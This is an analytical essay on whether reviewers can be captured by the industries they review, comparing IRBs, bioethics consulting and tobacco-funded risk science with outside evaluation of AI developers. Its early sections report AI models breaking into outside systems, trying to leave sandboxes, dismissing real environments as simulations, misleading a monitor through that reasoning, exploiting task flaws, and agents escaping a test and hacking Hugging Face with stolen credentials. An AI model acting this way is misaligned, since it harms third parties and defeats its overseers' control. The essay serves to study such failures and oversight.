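- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These incidents did real harm, though much less than such a model could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which the testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and it took unauthorised actions there. Better isolation would have prevented the four misconfigured cases, but not changed how the models behaved once they had access.

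The number of known incidents depended on how hard Anthropic looked, so a developer that searched less would have reported fewer. On July 30, Anthropic reported three after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August, it found the fourth in transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that convenient belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

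Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers removing the training a mistake. This case is unusually good evidence about the quality of a decision, because it shows what the tests could detect and how much weight the company gave them.

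### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, the results will make it look safer than it is. The 2026 incidents suggest that a model may also behave worse when its environment appears to be simulated, which can cause real harm if it is actually acting on the internet.

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran several models through them. One simulation was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Another tested whether models doing ordinary software work would try to leave their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

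| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but the ranking depends on the test. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 did so more often by Anthropic's own figures.

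In every run of the hacking exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true because Anthropic had built it. So the newer models' rates could be lower because they were less likely to conclude that the exercise was fake or because they were more careful even when they did, and Anthropic found some of both. The rates also can't be used to predict behaviour in ordinary use, since the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up.

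More realistic tests would help, but more capable models may detect smaller flaws in them. Researchers can also compare test results with what monitors find in actual use, but monitors make mistakes too. One that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

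### What could count as success in alignment?

Compliance will also be the easiest thing to measure in alignment, because California's SB 53 and similar laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. As happened with IRBs, the field could spend decades measuring compliance without learning whether it protects anyone.

Counting harm is more informative but will rarely be conclusive. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but the runs involved different models, tasks and levels of access, so nobody can apply that rate to the next model. A reactor may run for 40 years, while developers replace their best models within months, and each replacement makes the old record less relevant. Researchers also hope never to observe the worst outcomes even once.

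Near misses are more frequent, but alignment researchers don't have event trees to show how close each one came to disaster. Anthropic made a start by checking which of its other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it analysed in depth. The filters that block cyberattacks in its public models would have stopped all three, and a separate check on risky actions by its coding agent would have stopped two. Doing this for every serious incident would show which safeguards tend to fail together.

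Decision quality is the most practical measure for now. Evaluators can test their own methods on a model with a known fault, much as GAO tested boards with a fictitious device. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. This version carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. The test can therefore identify at least one faulty model, though a fairer trial would use evaluators who did not know which model had the fault.

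Before a release, evaluators could also record how often they expect a model to misbehave in particular kinds of use, then compare these forecasts with what monitors find later. Anthropic's evaluators would have scored badly on Mythos 5. Outsiders could use such scores to judge how far to trust the next assessment, but they could check the forecasts only if developers shared their monitoring data.

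## How did the industries under review gain influence over the two fields?

Companies in the industries under review could choose who reviewed them, hire the experts, pay for research centres and lobby over how much proof a regulator needed. It helped them that nobody can measure how much harm a review board or a risk assessment prevents, so outsiders can't easily tell a lenient review from a good one. None of this proves a particular finding wrong. To show capture, a critic still has to compare the verdict with that of a competent reviewer who has no stake in the outcome.

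### Choosing the reviewer

The first IRBs were committees inside universities and hospitals. In 1981 the FDA began to require review of drug trials outside such institutions, for example in doctors' private offices, and commercial boards grew up to serve them. GAO calls these boards "independent" because they belong to no institution that runs or sponsors research, but they earn fees from the people whose studies they review. Their share of drug research has roughly doubled:

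| Year | University boards | Independent boards |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 56% | 25% |
| 2020 | 48% | 41% |
| 2021 | 42% | 48% |

FDA officials warned that the pandemic may have distorted the data for the last two years, because universities and hospitals stopped much of their research. In 2021, two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled 92 percent of the drug research that independent boards reviewed, or about 44 percent of all the drug research in the data.

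Much of this growth has innocent causes. Companies paid for more trials, federal rules pushed studies at several sites towards using a single board, and commercial boards are fast. Two of them told GAO they took about three weeks from submission to approval, while two boards inside research institutions took about 18 weeks. Some of the people GAO interviewed credited private equity with better training and staffing, but most of the experts worried that investors' desire for profit or speed would make boards less attentive to harm.

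Elizabeth Warren was one of the senators who had asked for the GAO study, and her office announced that the private equity takeover had made conflicts of interest worse (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). GAO's evidence for this was mainly interviews. FDA inspectors did find serious violations in 7 percent of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent overall, but the FDA does not choose boards at random, and many of the violations concerned paperwork. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because universities earn money from the research their boards approve.

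GAO's undercover test of 2009 is better evidence. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009) describes how investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent a study of the device to three independent boards that asked for little initial paperwork. Coast IRB, in Colorado, approved it unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". An employee of the second board called the study "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

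Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that the applicants had claimed FDA clearance for the device. They had lied, and detecting fraud is not a review board's job, but Coast could have checked the claim in a public FDA database, and the other boards considered the study itself dangerous. Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee behind the test, said that nobody at Coast had looked at the data cited in the proposal, or they would have found that it didn't exist (BioWorld reported the hearing). Coast agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

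All three boards were independent and two of them rejected the study, so commercial review is not always lenient. The applicant's freedom to choose is a bigger problem, because a company needs only one approval. If each board has a one in three chance of approving a bad study and the boards judge independently, a company that can try three in turn will get approval with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell a board about earlier reviews by other boards. It dropped the idea in 2006, having seen little sign that sponsors went from board to board seeking approval.

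GAO's investigators found a hint that review boards can attract business by promising speed. They set up a fake board that advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery.

### Bioethicists on company boards

Around 2000, biotechnology companies began to recruit bioethicists for their own ethics boards. Glenn McGee, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, resigned from the ethics board of Advanced Cell Technology, a small company that worked on cloning and human embryonic stem cells. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Bioethics professor loses his job only to find his philosophy* (2001), he warned companies against seeking "a rubber stamp from Socrates" and complained that Advanced Cell Technology had since used the board for public relations without answering concerns about its conduct.

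Ronald Green, a professor of religion at Dartmouth, chaired the board after McGee left. In *Under advisement*, Green defends such work, arguing that it keeps academics at the front of their fields and helps ensure that companies apply new science ethically.

In July 2001 Green gave the Associated Press only a short synopsis of the board's guidelines. According to the story in the Berkeley Daily Planet (2001), the guidelines required researchers to destroy embryos before the fifteenth day. Embryonic stem cells start to specialise after two weeks and become less valuable to scientists, so the company gave up little by accepting the limit. Mary Warnock's inquiry in Britain, which had no stake in the company, had recommended a 14-day limit in 1984, so the board's limit need not be a sign of capture. Outsiders could not check the other guidelines in the same way because Green kept the text private.

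Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, attacked corporate consulting in the London Review of Books in 2002. He named twelve companies, including Pfizer and Eli Lilly, that had reportedly hired bioethicists. In his account, companies preferred influential people, such as directors of bioethics centres, journal editors and presidents of societies. He thought an adviser who enjoys being consulted by the powerful has a reason to offer only "the occasional whisper" of criticism. He had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised the industry behind it.

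Two bioethics societies had already convened a task force on consulting for private companies. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002) presented its conclusions, which neither society endorsed. Elliott reported that the task force approved of paid consulting, that eight of its ten members had done such work, and that they declined to say which companies had paid them or how much, although the journal's policy called for disclosure. A commentary in the same issue, *Who will watch the watchers?* (2002), called the publication "troubling".

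Few bioethicists had rules on industry funding to follow. CSPI, a consumer group, looked at 89 bioethics organisations and found only one with a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. That was the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics, which itself took industry money. Of 53 bioethics journals, two had published disclosure requirements.

Laurie Zoloth, a member of the task force, defended consulting in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*. Hospitals pay ethicists for advice and few people object, so she saw no reason to treat a drug company differently. "All money comes from somewhere," she said. She added that unpaid advisers also gain prestige and access to secrets, which can influence them as much as a fee. She recommended that ethicists disclose every client and never advise a company alone.

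Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, an unsigned reply to a later article by Elliott, objected that he had listed grants without examining the papers they paid for. The writer knew of no paper that a company had "bought". One Pfizer grant had supported an article that criticised drug companies' gifts to doctors, which Pfizer itself gave. The writer was defending his own funded work, but he had a point, because a list of grants shows only who might have influenced a paper, and finding out whether they did requires reading it.

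Both sides can cite the Hastings Center's experience. According to First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*, Eli Lilly stopped funding the Center after its journal criticised Prozac, a Lilly drug. Lilly's funding had not stopped the Center from publishing the criticism, but other centres could now see that they might lose money if they criticised a funder. Neither Elliott nor his opponents compared what paid and unpaid bioethicists concluded about the same cases, so the argument stayed largely about motives.

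### A journal editor at a stem-cell company

In December 2011 McGee, then editor of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, became president for ethics and strategic initiatives at Celltex Therapeutics. The Houston company stored and multiplied people's stem cells for treatments that the FDA had not approved. The journal did not immediately announce the move, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Second Editor Leaves Ethics Journal in Less Than a Year* (2012). John Lantos, a paediatrician, left the editorial board in protest. He asked people to imagine the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* staying on after taking a job at the drug company Merck.

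David Magnus, who took over as co-editor in March, replied that McGee had already decided to leave the journal before accepting the job at Celltex. Magnus said that some of the board had known this, and that McGee had no role in the journal's content in the intervening weeks. McGee resigned from Celltex on February 28, 2012.

Elliott wrote about the affair for the online magazine *Slate*, which soon withdrew his article and apologised to McGee. According to Retraction Watch's *Slate retracts story on Glenn McGee and Celltex following lawsuit threats* (2012), *Slate* said the article had not met its standards for verification and fairness, while Elliott said it contained only minor errors, which he had offered to correct, and that the magazine feared a lawsuit. McGee's lawyers had threatened legal action if the article stayed up.

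This was a serious conflict of interest, but the evidence suggests it was not capture. McGee held both jobs for less than three months, and his critics did not point to an article that Celltex had influenced.

Texas had decided to let doctors give patients their own stem cells in trials if an IRB approved. In September 2012 the FDA told Celltex that multiplying the cells counted as making a drug. Celltex (2012) answered that it made identical copies of a patient's own cells, which should not count as drugs. On the same day the FDA sent a warning letter to the IRB that had approved Celltex's procedures, but RAPS reported that the FDA did not fault the board for that approval.

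The journal's articles on painkillers are a more likely example of industry capture. In August 2012, after its own inquiry, the journal published a long correction to its November 2010 issue on pain medicine. At least 8 of the 23 authors had conflicts of interest that the journal had not disclosed. The Center for Health Journalism reported that authors with drug-company funding had used the journal to argue for wider use of painkillers. Several articles took positions that suited their authors' funders, though some of these authors may have held those views before any company paid them.

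### Ethics money from the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, was the largest early funder of research on the ethics of genetics. James Watson, who first led the American project at the National Institutes of Health, set aside about 3 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The share later rose to 5 percent, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. This money came from a government programme, not a company, but the scholars still depended on the people whose work they studied.

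Watson said publicly that the history of eugenics obliged geneticists to face these questions early. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, wrote in *The Clone Age* (1999) that Watson had admitted wanting a group that would talk a great deal and get nothing done. Andrews resigned in 1996 in a dispute over the group's independence, and the group ceased to exist within about a year. Eric Juengst, the programme's first director, defended the programme as a rare case of scientists paying for criticism of their own work. Expert panels judged the applications, and scholars could publish what they liked.

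Much of the research had practical value. Scholars documented how employers and insurers might misuse genetic information, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that restricted both but not genome scientists. The programme covered the genome project's "implications", which assumed that the project would go ahead. Whether the $3 billion would have done more good elsewhere in medicine was outside its scope. The scholars could therefore reach honest conclusions on every question they studied without threatening their funder.

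The fixed share did give the field one protection, because an administrator who disliked the research could not cut its total funding without going to Congress. An individual scholar could still lose a grant.

### Tobacco companies and the standard of proof

In a January 1993 risk assessment, the EPA found that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer and estimated that these cancers kill about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz used these documents in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001) to trace how Philip Morris responded to the assessment.

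Philip Morris and a public relations firm set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. They recruited other industries and added other issues, partly to hide tobacco's role. In Europe, Philip Morris also promoted a code of "good epidemiological practices". Versions of it would have led regulators to discount any study that found a relative risk below 2. Relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For lung cancer in non-smokers who live with a smoker, it is about 1.2 to 1.3.

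Suppose, for example, that 4 in 1,000 unexposed people and 5 in 1,000 exposed people get a cancer. The relative risk is 5/4, or 1.25. If 10 million people are exposed, there are 10,000 extra cancers, and a regulator who followed such a rule would ignore all of them.

The companies had a serious scientific argument. Small relative risks can easily result from error, for instance if some people counted as non-smokers used to smoke, and many epidemiologists with no tobacco funding were wary of them. The companies also objected that the EPA had used a 90 percent confidence interval where 95 percent was usual. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina largely agreed and threw out the main parts of the assessment. An appeals court reversed him in 2002 because it held that courts could not review the assessment, and it did not rule on the science. In 2006 the US Surgeon General, with far more data,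 again concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

Caution about small relative risks is reasonable, but a fixed cut-off is not, because it would apply no matter how many good studies agreed. The documents also prove that an industry set out to change the standard, and accusations of capture usually lack such proof. But the EPA did not change its conclusion, so the attempt at capture failed in its main aim.

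Tobacco companies may have had more lasting success in influencing general rules. *Working the System* (2010), by Katherine Smith, Gary Fooks and colleagues, uses British American Tobacco's files to show that the company organised a campaign to make the European Union assess what proposed laws would cost businesses. The EU adopted such assessments, but many people without tobacco money also wanted them, so it is hard to say how much difference the company made. Chemical companies later fought the EPA's IRIS programme over similar questions of proof.

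### Who paid for the Harvard Center?

John Graham founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis in 1989 and raised much of its money from companies. In 2001 President George W. Bush nominated him to run the White House's regulatory office. The consumer group Public Citizen responded with *Safeguards at Risk* (2001), which listed more than 100 companies and trade associations among the Center's donors. Using the tobacco documents, the group also reported that Graham had asked Philip Morris for money, returned its cheque because of his school's policy on tobacco funding, and then accepted money from Kraft, a food company that Philip Morris owned.

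Graham and his supporters replied that the Center disclosed its donors, also received government grants, and let its researchers publish whatever they found. The Senate confirmed him 61 to 37.

The Center's work on mobile phones is a partial test of whether industry had captured it. In a 2000 study funded by AT&T Wireless, the Center advised against rushing to restrict drivers' calls, which suited the sponsor. By 2002 far more drivers had phones, and researchers at the Center estimated that the resulting crashes cost about as much as the calls were worth, which made a ban much easier to defend. A captured center would have had little reason to publish that estimate. In office, Graham also pressed the FDA to make food companies list trans fats on their labels, which was not in Kraft's interest.

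These cases suggest that Graham sincerely wanted regulators to count costs, and that companies supported him because they liked the results he usually reached. Such support can distort a field even when the researcher is sincere. Suppose ten risk analysts hold honest views that range evenly from very cautious to very permissive. If industry pays for large research centres for the three most permissive, nobody changes their mind, but those three will publish more, train more students and testify more often. Checking one analyst's judgments for bias would not reveal this, so it helps to look also at which analysts did not receive funding for a centre.

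### Which safeguards work?

Disclosure is the easiest and most common safeguard. It failed at the *American Journal of Bioethics*, where readers did not learn about the conflicts of interest for almost two years. Elliott thinks even full disclosure would change little. In BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?*, he points to research in which doctors who took a company's gifts were more likely to prescribe its drugs, even when they believed the gifts had not influenced them.

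Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they also had to disclose this incentive. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning left them free to exaggerate. The result is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, although guessing the value of coins is very different from running a drug trial.

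Federal rules already require IRB members to recuse themselves, or stay out of a decision, when they have a conflict of interest. GAO cites surveys of members at academic institutions. Among those with conflicts, the share who did not always disclose them fell from 45 percent in 2005 to 20 percent in the 2015 study. But a quarter of the members with conflicts in the later study had voted on research in which they had an interest. Experts told GAO that they knew of no evidence that conflict-of-interest rules make decisions more ethical or volunteers safer.

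Recusal also helps little when the whole board depends on the applicant's fees, since every member would have to leave. Federal rules don't require boards to manage that kind of conflict, but some commercial boards voluntarily bar their sales staff from meetings and forbid members to own shares in the company.

Pooled funding breaks the link between a particular sponsor and a particular result. Since 1980, the EPA and vehicle manufacturers have shared the core costs of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has an independent governing board. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The institute gave the raw data to a new team, which largely confirmed the original findings in 2000. Carmakers had helped pay for a result that supported stricter limits on exhaust fumes. One case can't show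 that pooling usually works, but this reanalysis meets the demand for a second reviewer with the same evidence better than anything in bioethics.

The best experimental evidence comes from outside both fields, from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

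Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced several changes together, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. An engineer could return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but an ethics board's judgment is much harder to check with repeat measurements.

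## How independent is alignment research of the companies it studies?

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest after researchers stopped the factories from choosing and paying them. AI developers normally choose the outside organisations that test their models or safety practices, decide what those organisations can see, and can stop inviting them. Alignment researchers may also depend on AI companies for jobs, or on donors who own shares in those companies.

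### Jobs and donors

Frontier developers employed only about 15 percent of the technical safety researchers on McAleese's 2025 list. Even if they employed three times as many as it shows, their share would be about a third, so most alignment researchers work elsewhere. The head count understates the developers' influence on the field, because their staff can study models that nobody else has. It also leaves out how many of the other researchers own shares in a developer, used to work for one or hope to.

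The donors have closer ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now trains frontier models. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about 71 percent of the money that Manifund expected funders to give in 2026.

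Anthropic's staff may soon become major donors too. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Much of this may go to other causes, but a tenth of $2 billion would give alignment groups $200 million, as much as Longview Philanthropy expected to give in 2026.

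A donor with shares in an AI company differs from a drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 organised an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. His role there is hard to explain as an attempt to protect his shares. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to judge because, without a list of its grants, nobody can check whether it funds research that is awkward for OpenAI. Donors can also shape a field just by funding researchers they already agree with, as the Harvard Center's history suggests.

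### A close network

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines this community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. According to the paper, people interested in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), longtermism (the view that we should give great weight to the far future) and existential risk had merged into one community. Its members recruited newcomers, paid for research and judged the results, and a few donors supported much of this activity. A student could learn from a forum which problems matter, get career advice and a grant from its users, and then publish the findings there.

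Later researchers have qualified this picture. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as one of several criticisms that safety researchers were too alike in their views and excluded outsiders, but they write that the field has since broadened to include technical work on governance. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. They compared 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

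Neither reply tests the claim about shared funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly leave institutional and incentive divides to sociologists and anthropologists, and Kasirzadeh is affiliated with both Google DeepMind and a university. The 2026 funding figures support Ahmed and colleagues' claim, since more than half the money in Manifund's table comes from one funder.

But a close network is not necessarily captured by the companies. If donors and researchers all worry about catastrophe, they are more likely to exaggerate the danger than to reassure the public, and a developer that wants to release a model quickly gains nothing from exaggeration. Some critics reply that talk of catastrophe makes the companies' products sound powerful and distracts from the harm those products already do. This could be true of general warnings, but it is less plausible for a finding that a particular model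 broke into another company's computers. In either case, the remedy is for people outside the network to check the work, a step that was missing from the papers Navaie examined.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and in that time the model could interfere with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on things an outsider can't learn from the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all of the model's uses.

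Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants the work, but recent incidents support the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose well before the stage at which outsiders usually test. Two of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal or early model.

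Working inside a company also lets researchers study how training changes a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users had asked for as one kind of training progressed. Seeing this requires copies of the model from different points in training, which only the developer has. If researchers find the problem early enough, the developer can change the training before it finishes, whereas an outsider who finds it after release can only publish a warning.

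Employing alignment researchers does not guarantee that they influence a company's decisions. Anthropic had its own alignment staff when it made a choice about Claude Mythos 5's training that it now considers a mistake.

### What the agreements allow

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The table compares three of the agreements.

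| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of past runs |
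| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or separate evidence, to use what employees say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

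EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's access, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes Apollo's publishing rights. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is unusually frank about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will study at least one unreleased model but can't publish anything about it, which is a serious limit because the risk from unreleased models is one of the main reasons for working inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

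METR will also work at OpenAI, where it plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is less clearly an outside check. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

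OpenAI's critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern about their manager might well keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

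Mowshowitz seems right that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised, but also that OpenAI chose credible assessors and let them in voluntarily.

### Does METR disagree with Anthropic?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times. In May 2026, it published its judgment that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates research (METR 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one.

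In October, METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review under older terms that the reviewers had accepted. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have found a problem that the report left out.

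METR had much better access for its next two publications. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. According to NPR, the study prompted new calls for regulation, so Anthropic had let outsiders publish something that could cost it money.

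This record is evidence against capture, at least in its crude form. METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's case was weaker, or its models nearer a threshold, than the company had concluded. It has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of both sides. A second reviewer's independent verdict would settle the matter, but the redactions prevent this because only METR and Anthropic have seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic could solve this by giving another evaluator the same material in confidence. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though Accenture is a doubtful choice because it has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025.

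Gyges (2026) is a harsher critic and considers the record irrelevant. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, too many friends at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have to step aside.

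Social ties could make METR's staff reluctant to embarrass people they like, though its published disagreements suggest that this hasn't stopped them so far. The objection about METR's authority is more serious. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic wants evaluators not to own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but any evaluator doing this kind of work depends on the company for access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding and independence.

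### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, Sinkewicz relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

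*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, but did not say what they had shared.

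Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

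Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. The question would then be whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI enforces it as strictly when a disclosure doesn't embarrass the company. The Foundation's safety committee could review the evidence privately and publish its conclusion, which would be more convincing than another statement from either side.

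Whatever the reason for the firings, they probably made other employees more careful. People who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about talking to METR have good reason to ask permission before they answer an evaluator's question. So even an evaluator with full access to the files may not hear about an important document.

### Are developers writing their own rules?

Developers also try to influence the laws that will govern them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026)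 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

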